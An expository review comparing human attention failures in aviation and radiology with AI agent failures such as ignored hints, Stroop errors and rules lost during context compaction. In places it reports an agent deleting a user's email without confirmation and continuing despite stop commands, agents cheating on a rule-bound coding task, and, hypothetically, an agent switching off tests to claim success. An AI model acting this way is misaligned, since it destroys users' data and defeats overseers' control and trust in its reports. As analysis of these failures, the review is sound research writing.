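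In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* (Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, 2011), 23 volunteers from French defense institutes steered a robot by watching video from its camera. While they were reading a message on a target, the robot's battery ran low and the robot began to drive itself back to base. The battery icon turned orange, the control mode flashed and the mission label changed. The volunteers had practiced this exact situation and knew to let the robot return.

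Eight of the 12 volunteers who saw only the normal warnings kept trying to read the target, and all eight said they had noticed none of the changes. For the other 11, the video disappeared for one second, then an explanation replaced it for three seconds and stayed over the returning video for three more. All 11 noticed the low battery and 10 let the robot go. Chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. Both groups had the same training, so this is good evidence that the failure was one of attention. It doesn't show which part of the remedy worked, because the robot stopped while the display removed the video and explained the problem.

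Flight schools teach students to look down at their instruments for no more than two seconds at a time. When a student stares for longer, an instructor may hold a map in front of the display so that the student has to look outside (*Time Interval*, 2019).

*Red Alert* (Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais, 2020) tested a faint orange-red flash that covered the whole radar screen for 0.3 seconds when two aircraft were getting too close. The 22 experienced air traffic controllers did not know about the flash beforehand. With it, they detected 69 percent of the alerts instead of 58 percent, and their average response time fell from 9.7 to 6.4 seconds.

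Half of the controllers worked out what the flash was for, and they detected 92 percent of alerts when it was on. The others detected 47 percent, and some of them thought the screen was faulty. That gap overstates the benefit of understanding the flash. The second group did about equally well with and without it. Since the average for all controllers without the flash was 58 percent, the first group must have detected about 69 percent without it. They gained about 23 points with the flash, and were probably better at spotting alerts to begin with.

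Interruptions can harm the task they interrupt. The flash did not harm the controllers' main task, but Imbert and colleagues (2014), in *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*, found that two attention-grabbing designs did. A simpler animated box captured attention without harming the task. In *Momentary lapse of control*, Dehais, Hodgetts and colleagues suggest removing information only when the operator has to change strategy, rather than using removal as another kind of alarm.

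Blajev and Curtis believe that automatic alerts for unstable approaches could do more than any other single measure. But the captain at Burbank landed despite 35 seconds of automatic warnings, so alerts may not always be enough. Singh proposes software that would calculate whether the crew still has time to stabilize the approach, which Burbank's pilots had to estimate for themselves.

### Why warnings and selection do little against surprises

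Warning people about inattentional blindness has limited use. A general warning that they might miss something leaves them without knowing what to look for or where, while a specific warning helps only with the thing it names, which is then no longer unexpected. Radiologists who have read about the gorilla experiment can look for gorillas, but that doesn't help them notice a forgotten catheter.

Training has the same limitation. Hults and colleagues note that its benefits tend to stay close to the tasks and materials people practiced with. Training can still help by teaching people which surprises to check for. In a simulated firefighting task that Singh reviews, volunteers who had nearly finished with one fire tended to complete it before turning to a more urgent one, but this tendency weakened on later attempts, when they knew an urgent fire might break out.

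Selecting people with ability tests helps little because the tests barely predict who will notice something unexpected. If half of all applicants would notice an unexpected object, and a test correlates 0.1 with the underlying tendency to notice, hiring only the top-scoring half would raise the share who notice to about 53 percent.

Selecting pilots for mental flexibility might do more to reduce plan continuation bias. In an experiment cited in Dehais and colleagues' review, pilots who made more errors on a card-sorting test of mental flexibility were also more likely to continue a simulated landing in bad weather. This is a correlation from one simulator study, which is far too little evidence to base hiring on.

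### What a wider question costs

Asking people a wider question is a more direct way to make them expect surprises. Radiologists who had a list of possible abnormalities hardly ever missed the breast mass, because with it they had a reason to look outside the lungs and knew what to look for there.

A longer list could also send healthy patients for unnecessary tests, and that result doesn't show how many. Suppose a list has six abnormalities, each occurring in two patients per 1,000, and raises detection of each from 34 to 97 percent, as happened with the mass. Radiologists would find about eight more abnormalities per 1,000 patients. If checking each item also produced a false alarm in 2 percent of healthy patients, there would be about 120 false alarms, or 16 for every extra finding. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the abnormalities are and how unpleasant the follow-up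 tests are.

The other drawback is time. At 30 seconds per item, six items would add three minutes, about as long as the radiologists in the gorilla study had to read a whole scan. No list can cover everything, so a hospital has to choose the findings that are common or dangerous enough to include.

Berman and Dismukes also want crews to ask the wider question "What if our assumptions are wrong?", along with how they would find out and whether they would find out in time. Crews have to ask early, before the workload builds up.

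### Matching the remedy to the failure

| Failure | Remedy that fits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentional blindness | A list naming what might be there, or a second reader with a different task | Strong for the list in one experiment, suggestive for the second reader |
| Cognitive tunneling | Interrupting the display the person is watching and explaining why | Good but small experiments |
| Fixation error | Making people consider what else could be wrong, or bringing in someone new | Mostly indirect |
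| Unretrieved knowledge, including forgotten intentions | Crisis cards, and reminders at the moment of action | Strong, but from simulations and laboratory tasks |
| Plan continuation bias | Limits fixed in advance, with compulsory calls and follow-up by the airline | Weak for limits alone, little tested for the rest |

The best indirect evidence on fixation comes from the chess experiment, in which master-level players found the shorter checkmate once the researchers changed the position to rule out the familiar one. A doctor can imitate this by asking what she would do if the problem were definitely not asthma, but the imitation is imperfect because she would still suspect asthma.

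None of the reminders work for a person who has already considered and rejected the alternative. The one robot operator who persisted despite the interruption did so deliberately, believing the battery would last. Dehais and colleagues expect people like this to ignore any display, so only a system that can overrule them would be certain to stop them. A milder option for airlines is to follow up on every landing from an unstable approach, including the ones that end well.

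## Information that AI agents have in front of them and do not use

A person can look at only one part of a cockpit at a time, so some remedies for tunneling direct the person's eyes to the right place. A language model, by contrast, has everything in its context available at every step, yet agents still act in ways that contradict something they have already read.

### How a transformer weighs its context

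Almost all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its output one token at a time. Its central operation is called attention. At each step, the model gives every item in the context a score for its relevance to that step. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 100 percent, then mixes the information from all the items in proportion to their weights:

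weight of an item = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all items

Suppose one item scores 5 and all the others score 0. Since e^5 is about 148 and e^0 is 1, the item gets 148 ÷ (148 + 99), or 60 percent, of the weight among 100 items. Among 10,000 items it is just as relevant, but it gets only 148 ÷ (148 + 9,999), or 1.5 percent, because more items share the weight.

Real models can counteract dilution because they have many attention heads, each with its own scores, and training can make those scores more extreme. A head that gave the item a score of 10 instead of 5 would put 69 percent of its weight on it, even among 10,000. Long contexts therefore don't have to cause failures, but models often do worse as the context grows. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls this "context rot" and gives it as one reason agents shorten their context before it is full.

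Like human attention, attention in a transformer is selective, depends on the task, and gives less weight to other items when it gives more to one. But a model cannot miss a sentence in its context the way a pilot can miss a warning light he never looked at, and it doesn't get tired. An agent does something like looking only when it must open a file or zoom in on part of an image to get the information into its context. A large attention weight also doesn't mean the model has noticed an item, because the item's information is mixed with other information, passes through many more layers, and may not change the output.

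Because the mechanisms differ so much, a model's wrong answer is poor evidence of anything like inattention. For a model, the equivalent of the full-attention control is to ask it directly about the cue. Without that check, a wrong answer shows only a performance gap, meaning the model did worse than the information in its context allowed, for unknown reasons.

### Hints in a story

*MixRea* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models overlook hints, using 2,246 multiple-choice questions. Each question comes with a short story and four pairs of events, and the right pair must fit both the question and a hint in the story. In an invented example, the story mentions that Ana's car is at the garage, and the question is what she would do if it rained on the day of her picnic. The right answer is that she moves the picnic indoors and takes the bus. In two wrong answers she also moves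 it indoors, but in one she drives her car there and in the other she paints a fence.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 21 models, answered 67.9 percent of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 25 percent. Its consistency, the share of stories on which it answered every question correctly, was 42.8 percent. Most of this gap arises because a story counts only if every answer is correct, though Cai and colleagues take it as a sign of unstable reasoning. The stories have 3.34 questions each on average, and a model that was right 67.9 percent of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get every question right on about 27 percent of stories of that length. Gemini did better than that, probably because its errors were concentrated in certain stories.

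Cai and colleagues also measured how often each model ignored the hint by counting how often it chose the unrelated event (the fence). The rate was 9.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 20 percent for the worst models. Their other figures imply that Gemini chose the event that contradicts the hint (driving the car) about 14 percent of the time. Gemini's true rate of ignoring hints could be higher than 9.4 percent, because a model that ignored the hint would have no reason to prefer any of the three answers that move the picnic indoors, and so would choose the fence only about a third of the time. It could also be lower, because a model that used the hint but reasoned badly might choose the fence too.

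Cai and colleagues compared how models performed on different sets of questions. Models did well when they had to reason about only the question or only the hint. They did worse when they had to combine the two, even when the text stated both outright, and worse still when the hint was implicit. Some of the difficulty therefore lies in combining information rather than noticing it. Cai and colleagues did not check whether a model that missed a particular hint could identify it when asked, so the comparison shows only a gap in performance between the sets.

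Asking the models to write questions about each sentence of the story before answering raised accuracy by 0.7 to 5.3 percentage points. Ordinary step-by-step prompting changed accuracy by −1.8 to +2.6 points. The newest model in the study is Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025.

### Zooming in on the right place

To search a very large image, an agent crops part of it, examines the enlarged piece, and then chooses where to crop next. Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PixelEyes* with 433 images and questions about tiny objects, such as what color a helmet is. The objects took up 0.07 percent of the image on average, or about 116 by 116 pixels in a picture 5,500 pixels wide.

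The agent Mini-o3 cropped a region containing the object in 78.5 percent of trials but answered only 44.3 percent of questions correctly. Gong and colleagues call this 34-point gap inattentional blindness. It resembles the result for the 12 radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla and didn't see it.

But the measure counts a crop as containing the object if it includes even one pixel of it, so a crop that clips the edge of the helmet counts, as does one that covers half the picture. Another agent in the same test, DeepEyes, cropped the object in 20.8 percent of trials and answered 39.7 percent correctly. Subtracting its accuracy from its crop rate would give a blindness of minus 19 points, so it must often have answered from the whole image or guessed. Gong and colleagues did not ask Mini-o3 the same questions again with a clean picture of each object, so this too is a performance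 gap.

Gong and colleagues' own agent, PixelEyes, uses a separate program to locate the object, outline it and crop tightly around it. The larger version cropped the object in 74.8 percent of trials and answered 55.2 percent correctly, a gap of about 20 points. This suggests that loose, cluttered crops caused some of Mini-o3's errors. But PixelEyes also uses a different underlying model, which answered 49.9 percent correctly before it was trained to search this way, so the method accounts for a gain of about 5 points. Gemini 3 Flash, a newer commercial model, answered 42.3 percent correctly.

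### Reading the word instead of naming the color

In the Stroop task, a person sees the word RED printed in blue and has to say "blue". People are slower when the word and the color conflict, but they stay accurate even on long lists. Patel, Wang and Fan gave the task to language models that can read images (*Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, preprint March 2025, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026).

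The PNAS Nexus press release *AI fails classic attention test* reports that GPT-4o correctly named 91 percent of the conflicting colors on lists of five words, 57 percent on lists of ten and 15 percent on lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 76 percent correctly on lists of 20 words and 24 percent on lists of 40. Both models did worse on lists that mixed matching and conflicting words, where their accuracy on the conflicting words fell almost to zero. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, gives lower figures for the long lists (1 percent for GPT-4o and 10 percent for Claude), which probably come from the mixed lists.

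Dolan reports that the models were nearly perfect at reading the words, and also at naming colors when the list consisted of colored strings of the letter X. This control used different images from the main test, but it makes a lack of ability an unlikely explanation for their failures. When they failed, they read the words instead of naming the colors.

The models' error resembles that of the pilots who accepted a change of route and then flew the usual one. In both cases, they gave a well-practiced response instead of following the instruction. The error differs from inattentional blindness because the color was what the models had been told to report. Patel thinks transformer attention can treat an instruction only as one consideration among others, while a person can suppress the habit altogether.

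TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that the researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a smaller sample in September 2025 and found only "slight" improvements. Patel and colleagues conclude that the limitation is fundamental to transformers. Five models from 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Patel also told Dolan that models could probably handle longer lists with more training data.

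When GPT-5 could write and run its own code, it did the task flawlessly. Patel considers this cheating, like a person blurring their eyes to avoid reading the words. That is fair if the aim is to measure control over a habit. If someone needs an agent to report colors correctly, running code is a good solution, provided the agent does it reliably. Patel says some of the models are inconsistent about this.

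### The same finding with a wider question

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, checked whether a model would report each cue when asked an open question. Shin wrote 64 short radiology descriptions, each mentioning a lung nodule and something life-threatening, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. The model received each description several times with different requests, including one for a detailed work-up of the nodule and one for all clinically significant findings. Shin later gave 24 of the descriptions to three larger models.

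The models reported the dangerous finding almost every time when given the open request. The table shows how often they mentioned it in the nodule work-up.

| Model | Descriptions | Mentioned the dangerous finding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64 | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 64 | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 24, with 9 usable pairs of answers | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 9% |
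| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | 96% |

The models could recognize the findings and each description was short, so ignorance and dilution are poor explanations. The models may just have done what the user asked. Shin replies that instructions also cause inattentional blindness in people, who miss the gorilla because an experimenter told them to count passes.

The comparison with the gorilla experiment holds only in part. Viewers who miss the gorilla say afterwards that they noticed nothing unusual, but Shin put the open request to the models separately, not as a follow-up to the nodule report. The results would be the same whether a model overlooked the collapsed lung or registered it and left it out because the user wanted only the nodule. Claude Opus 4.8 clearly registered both the finding and the limits of the request, since it flagged "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite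 the nodule-only request". The other models' answers are less informative. Shin's result is therefore more than a performance gap, but it does not demonstrate inattention.

Another of Shin's experiments weakens the comparison with people, who tend to miss more when their main task is harder. Shin varied the number of questions about the nodule from none to three. A single question cut reports of the dangerous finding from 100 percent to almost nothing, but with three questions Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned it 88 percent of the time. Answers were shortest with one question, averaging 189 characters, and grew to 1,046 with three. The OpenAI models' reporting did not recover with longer answers. For some models, then, the omission seems to depend on how narrow an answer the question invites rather than on the model's workload.

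Shin also pasted a star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked models to count the ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything, including anything unexpected or artificial. Unlike most researchers who study experts, Shin also tested images with nothing added. When asked to describe everything in these images, GPT-4o claimed to see an artificial object in 36 percent of them, so some of its correct reports may have been right by chance.

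These results all come from a single author, Shin, who used two language models to judge the answers. When Shin had the nodule reports scored again, the share in which GPT-4o omitted the dangerous finding fell from 92 percent to 80 percent. The judges may have disagreed about the rest. Both figures are large, and so is the difference between model families.

### Prohibitions that fade

Agents often work through dozens of steps under rules that the user gave at the start. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares prohibitions with requirements, such as including a status line in every reply. In the worst case, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a prohibition 73 percent of the time at the fifth turn, 33 percent at the 16th and 20 percent at the 25th. It followed the requirements 100 percent of the time throughout.

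Dilution alone can't explain the difference, because both kinds of rule were equally far back in the conversation. A more plausible explanation is that each status line stays in the context and serves as an example for the next reply, while obeying a prohibition adds no such example. People also often fail to carry out their intentions when nothing reminds them.

These figures measure whether Mistral Large 3 obeyed the prohibition, not whether it could still have stated it at the 25th turn, so they show only a performance gap. If it could have stated the rule, the rule would be a good candidate for knowledge the model had but didn't retrieve; otherwise, the problem would be closer to forgetting.

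### Instructions lost in a summary

Long tasks exceed the maximum size of an agent's context. Most agents handle this by context compaction, in which a model summarizes the work so far and the software replaces the original with the summary. If the summary leaves out a rule, the rule is no longer in the agent's context.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, reported that an agent running on the open-source assistant OpenClaw had started deleting her email. Fortune (2026) quotes her post about telling the agent to confirm before acting and "watching it speedrun deleting your inbox". She said the setup had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction" (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*).

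That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Yue had deleted instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports that the agent continued despite her repeated commands to stop. A summary written before those commands can't have removed them. The agent may not have received them until it had finished a run of steps, or it may have received them and carried on.

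Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, set up a similar situation. They told an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete but not to act until they said so. They let the context grow to 100,000 tokens and summarized it. Then they sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletions.

The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8 percent), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions (37 percent) in which the summary dropped the rule. The pattern is clear, although the sessions are not fully independent because they came from 20 random starting points with five versions of the final message.

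Where the rule had disappeared, the agent could not have stated it if asked. The oversight happened a step earlier, when the model writing the summary had the rule in its context and left it out. Likewise, when a nurse follows an incomplete handover note, the colleague who wrote the note made the mistake.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the rule in the first message after the summary. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, even though the rule was in the newest message. Some summaries had recast the task as deleting unwanted email, so the agent may have had two conflicting descriptions of its job. Wang and colleagues did not ask the agent what the rule was, so these 13 cases are a performance gap.

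*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested whether agents break rules because their context is summarized or because the summary omits the rules. Agents committed no violations when they had the full context or a summary that kept the rules, but 87 percent of runs ended in a violation when the summary left the rules out. The test covered four areas of work where violations were especially likely, so 87 percent is not a typical rate.

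### What summaries keep

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined more capable agents on tasks that ran for hours. In one task, the agent had to recreate a program without copying the original, using the internet or building on the original's code. Although the summarizing model had instructions to keep such constraints, the average summary by GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The losses accumulated because each summary drew on the one before and nothing restored a missing rule. Averaged over the models, the first summary dropped 0.92 rules and the tenth dropped 1.93.

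The researchers also studied 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. Of the 269 user instructions they extracted, 81 percent were still in the next summary. The summaries lost 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone.

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model summarizes what it needs to continue the task, and prohibitions matter only for continuing it correctly. If a summary omits a feature, the agent may find traces of it in the files it has written, but an instruction not to touch a folder usually exists only in the conversation. This would also explain why summarizing hardly affected the benchmark scores of the two models with the largest contexts, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, since those scores reward finishing the task.

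Wang and colleagues found a much lower survival rate, averaging 17 percent. They mostly used smaller open models to write the summaries, and they added most of their rules to long conversations on unrelated subjects. Such rules are easier to lose than instructions that arise from the work itself. However, no summarizer kept more than 28.6 percent of 126 rules that occurred naturally in coding tasks, so the artificial setup does not explain the whole difference.

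Agents also break rules that they have not lost. In the program-copying task, Salle and colleagues found that agents began to cheat before the first summary, while the rules were still in the context. Cheating could even cause some rules to be lost, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to write it down. Without questioning the agents when the cheating began, nobody can tell whether they had overlooked the rules or knowingly broken them.

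### Remedies for lost rules and omitted findings

The best-tested remedy for rules lost in summaries is to keep them in a separate list. Wang and colleagues had a small language model pick out any standing instructions in each user message and add them to a list, which the agent received along with every summary. The list held 90 to 95 percent of the rules, compared with 1 to 12 percent for the summaries alone. They then had agents choose between two actions, only one of which obeyed the rule. Agents with just a summary chose correctly about 54 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, and agents with the list did so 93 to 96 percent of the time.

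Compiling the list took at most 13 seconds for a context of 100,000 tokens. The small model only adds to the list, so a rule that the user later withdraws could stay in force. In the main tests, Wang and colleagues used only 15 different rules, which they had written themselves, and real users may phrase theirs less clearly.

Simpler measures helped less. Labeling rules as important raised the share that survived from 9 to 22 percent with one summarizer and from 24 to 38 percent with another. A prompt written to preserve rules kept fewer than 40 percent of them in long chats. Summarizing a context of 10,000 tokens instead of 100,000 preserved about 90 percent in the best case, but an agent that summarizes so early must do it far more often, and each summary can lose more information.

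Salle and colleagues saved the complete history to a file and told the agent where to find it. This did not improve task scores for any model, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark fell from 0.38 to 0.24. They did not measure whether the file helped agents follow rules. It seems unlikely to, because an agent that has lost a rule has no particular reason to look for it.

Shin tested whether a second model could catch critical findings that the first had left out. GPT-4o mini wrote the nodule report, and the second model received the same description with an open request to flag anything critical missing from the report. GPT-4o mini had mentioned none of the 24 dangerous findings, and the second model caught all of them. With only 24 cases, the second model's true detection rate could still be as low as about 86 percent.

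The second model also raised three false alerts on 24 descriptions that contained nothing dangerous. At that rate, if one scan in 100 had an unrequested critical finding, 1,000 scans would produce about ten real alerts and 124 false ones. One of the three false alerts disputed the advice about the nodule, and the other two pointed out that the report did not mention certain normal results. None invented an emergency, so a doctor could dismiss them quickly. Like the list of abnormalities that helped radiologists find the breast mass, the second model asks a wider question and raises more false alarms as a result.

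Software can enforce some rules regardless of what the model reads or remembers. An email program could refuse every deletion until the user clicked to approve it. That would have stopped all 30 unauthorized sessions in the inbox experiment, including the two in which the summary had kept the rule. It would not help with an instruction such as "keep the tone friendly", which is harder for a program to check. A user who has to approve hundreds of deletions may also soon stop reading the requests.

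## AI agents that keep to a failing plan

An agent can have all its instructions in its context and still keep to a plan that produces one poor result after another. Suppose a coding agent has edited one file 40 times to fix a bug, and the tests still fail. It might edit the file again because of the work already put into it, which would be escalation of commitment. It might make another similar edit because its context is full of them, regardless of the failures. Or it might recognize the failures and switch off the tests so that it can report the job as done. All three agents would look stubborn to a user, but telling an agent to disregard past effort would help only with the first, and locking the test settings would stop only the third.

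### Does past investment sway a model?

In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, people playing company executives saw how an earlier investment in one of two divisions had done, then divided more money between the two. They gave the most to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini on four versions of this task, with 6,500 trials in all.

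When the model decided alone, it did the opposite. It had $20 million to divide and gave a failing division an average of $4.65 million if it had chosen that division earlier, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. A recovering division got more than $14 million in both cases. As an adviser, the model never supported an executive who wanted to put more money into a failing division. But it supported moving money out of a failing division only 13 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for a recovering one. The adviser experiment is hard to interpret because a sensible adviser would support moving money out of the failing division more often.

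In the other two versions, two instances of the model discussed the decision. They escalated in 249 of 251 trials when they were equals, and in 115 of 249 when one was in charge and the other only advised. Every pair was responsible for a choice that had gone badly, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the past choice from the effect of the discussion. The paper's figures also conflict. It gives the average share of money for one division as 46.2 percent in one group, 99.2 percent in the other and 48.7 percent overall, but two groups of almost equal size with those averages would give about 73 percent overall.

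In the last version, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for more than 20 years, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce with a child's college fees to pay. It gave that division 69 percent of a $50 million budget on average. An executive in that position has a current financial reason to prop up the division, so this may not be a sunk cost effect. The 2,000 trials also contain less information than their number suggests, because the reported quartiles imply that at least half of the answers were either 64.61 or 83.60 percent.

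Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk cost effect in the open model gpt-oss-120B. Bose asked it whether to continue various projects and compared the answers with and without a sentence about money already spent. Across 12 conditions with 160 answers each, the difference was exactly zero in nine and at most 1.9 percentage points in the others, compared with about 35 points in people. But each scenario stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. If these statements led the model to abandon the project every time, no sunk cost effect could appear.

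### A fishing game and a false trail

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, by Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), includes a game in which the player fills fishing nets, each with one kind of animal. The player gets a new offer of each kind on every turn, and switching to another animal empties the net. Suppose a net takes 40 animals to fill and the player has 10 crabs. If crabs now come three at a time and octopuses jump to eight, filling the net will take ten more turns with crabs but only five with octopuses, so the player should switch.

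Molinaro and colleagues calculated how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. A perfect player would score 0, and a stubborn one would score higher. People averaged 3.17, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.49, Qwen3 32B 2.67 and GPT-5 4.55. Centaur, a model trained further on data from psychology experiments, scored −1.68, which means it switched too readily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no measurable score because it gave up its first choice in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those 10.

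Persistence did GPT-5 little harm, as it filled 36.7 nets on average against 38.6 for people. Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people but filled only 34.1 nets, partly because it more often picked the wrong animal when it switched. A model can therefore score close to people on persistence and still have a different weakness. A high score also doesn't show that a model gave weight to past effort, since a model that never compared the offers, or that tended to repeat its last move, would score high too.

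Molinaro and colleagues found a clear case of repetition in another game, in which players choose a potion to brew and guess the recipe. GPT-5.4, playing through a web browser, tended to choose the same potion and ingredients again whether or not they had worked. In at least half of its runs, it did not brew a single potion successfully during the learning phase.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, used a task closer to everyday agent work. An agent searched a small collection of invented documents to answer questions such as which organization the curator of a fictional event had founded. Its context already contained ten searches, written by the researchers, that followed the event's organizing committee to the wrong organization. The agent could then search or open documents 12 more times in total. Xiao and Yu counted the agent as having switched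 if any of its searches returned mostly documents from the trail leading to the right organization. As a control, they gave the same agents a history of ten irrelevant searches.

With no history, all nine models switched every time. With the irrelevant history, eight still switched every time, and Qwen3-Next switched 87 percent of the time. With the false trail, Qwen3-Next switched only 23.5 percent of the time. Compared with the irrelevant history, the switching rate fell by 17 percentage points for GLM-5, 15 for Claude Opus 5, 7 to 8 for three other Claude models, and 4 to 5 for two GPT-5.6 models. The rate for MiniMax M2.5 did not change.

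This is good evidence that a record of unproductive work can keep an agent from switching, and that the length of the record is not the main reason. It is much weaker evidence of a sunk cost effect. Xiao and Yu also summarized the ten searches in the prompt, describing them as either the agent's own work or a previous assistant's notes, and found no clear difference in any model. Qwen3-Next switched 8 percentage points less often after the other assistant's work. That could be due to chance, and reluctance to waste its own effort should have made it switch less often after its own work instead. Some agents that never switched may also have accepted the wrong organization as the answer, in which case the record misled them.

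### Why the four studies disagree

| Study | Task | Source of the history | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkett and colleagues, model alone | Dividing a budget | An earlier choice by the model or a predecessor | Less money for a failing division it had chosen |
| Barkett and colleagues, executive with a life story | Dividing a budget | A biography in the prompt | 69 percent to the failing division |
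| Bose | Continuing or abandoning a project | One sentence in the prompt | No effect |
| Molinaro and colleagues | Playing a game over many turns | The model's own moves | From switching too readily to hardly ever switching |
| Xiao and Yu | Searching for an answer | Ten searches written by the researchers | Eight of nine models switched less |

The questionnaires describe the failure in words, so the model only has to respond sensibly to the description. In the game and the search task, the agent isn't told that its plan is failing and has to infer this from its results, much as the crew approaching Little Rock had to piece together the storm from separate reports. Models may therefore be better at deciding what to do about a failing plan than at noticing that it is failing. The four studies have no model in common, so differences between models could also explain part of the disagreement.

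A supplied history is an imperfect substitute for work the agent did itself. Xiao and Yu also had agents make their own searches, but rigged the first five sets of results to favor the false trail. In runs that got past those five searches, Claude Opus 5 switched 85 percent of the time, the same rate as with the supplied history. Claude Haiku 4.5 switched in 49 percent, against 93 percent with the supplied history, and Qwen3-Next switched in 24 of 25. But many agents answered before making a sixth search, including Qwen3-Next in 175 of its 200 runs, and those that continued probably differed from those that stopped. The experiment also had no matching control, so it remains unclear whether agents cling more to a trail they found themselves than to one they were given.

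A model may also recognize a famous experiment and produce the expected result. In another part of Bose's study, other participants gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of some lines. The model gpt-oss-120B never agreed with them unless the prompt named the experiment, in which case it agreed 83 percent of the time, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Naming the sunk cost experiment had no such effect, and neither did replacing the textbook scenarios with invented ones, so recognition is a poor explanation for Bose's negative result.

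Some of the other results are better explained by the models recognizing the experiment or having seen its data. Barkett and colleagues kept the 1967 and 1972 dates from Staw's original materials, and their prompt for the executive with a life story said to weigh the decision as a leader confronting sunk costs. The data from people playing the fishing game were public, so Molinaro and colleagues can't rule out that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that behaved most like people, had trained on them.

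### Repeating a step that has already failed

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as an agent repeating exactly the same tool call and getting exactly the same result, so checking a download twice is not a loop if the second check shows progress. In one example, an agent counting servers on a grid searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same one each time, because it never marked that server as visited.

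The small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29 percent of tasks when it had its full history, and in 57 percent when software summarized the history to save space. Chen and colleagues then kept or deleted the record of the latest call in 300 histories. The model repeated that call 3 percent of the time with the record and 49 percent without it. Much of the looping therefore resembles forgetting more than persistence. But in a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call that was still in its context word for word.

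*Feedback That Backfires*, by Gumaan (2026), suggests one reason. Gumaan took six very small models and measured how likely each was to produce a particular faulty call before and after the context recorded that the call had failed:

corrective gain = log P(call | context before) − log P(call | context with the failure)

The gain would be positive if the models learned from the failure, but it was negative for all six, at about −1.03 per token. The odds of each token of the faulty call therefore rose by a factor of about 2.8 (e^1.03). When the models had to choose among four possible calls, the probability of the faulty one rose from 6 to 54 percent.

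Most of this effect did not depend on the error message. Gumaan replaced the message with an acknowledgment that reported neither success nor failure, and found that the presence of the call's text accounted for 83 percent of the effect. Telling the models not to repeat the call did not help, but replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76 percent of the effect.

Chen and colleagues found that a record of a call prevents repetition, and Gumaan found that it causes repetition, but the two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues studied calls that their agent had chosen itself, so deleting the record put the agent back in the situation that had led to the call. Gumaan likewise found that deleting failed attempts produced more exact repeats than any other method in the study. But Gumaan's main measurement used faulty calls that the researcher had written. The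 models had almost no tendency to produce these calls at first, so seeing them could hardly make them less likely. Gumaan's models also had at most 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than those behind most working agents, and stronger models may learn more from an error message.

Larger models also fail more often on tasks in which they loop. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48 percent of the tasks in which it looped and 12 percent of the others. Hard tasks could cause both the loops and the failures, and Chen and colleagues' remedy gives this some support. They trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that had eventually got it out of a loop. The share of tasks with loops fell from 57 to 6 percent, but its completion rate rose only from 25.1 to 25.9 percent. The larger Qwen3-32B gained more, from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Loops therefore probably cause some failures and are a symptom in others.

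Blocking an agent's repeated tool calls does not give it a better plan. When software blocked the repeats and returned the earlier result, Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat a call in 71 percent of tasks, about as often as without blocking. Choosing a suitable tool once is evidently a different skill from changing course when the choice doesn't work. In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), the model Jev-1.13.0 picked the right tool in all 200 single-choice tests but repeated steps in 159 of 334 interactive tasks, and it failed 135 of those 159.

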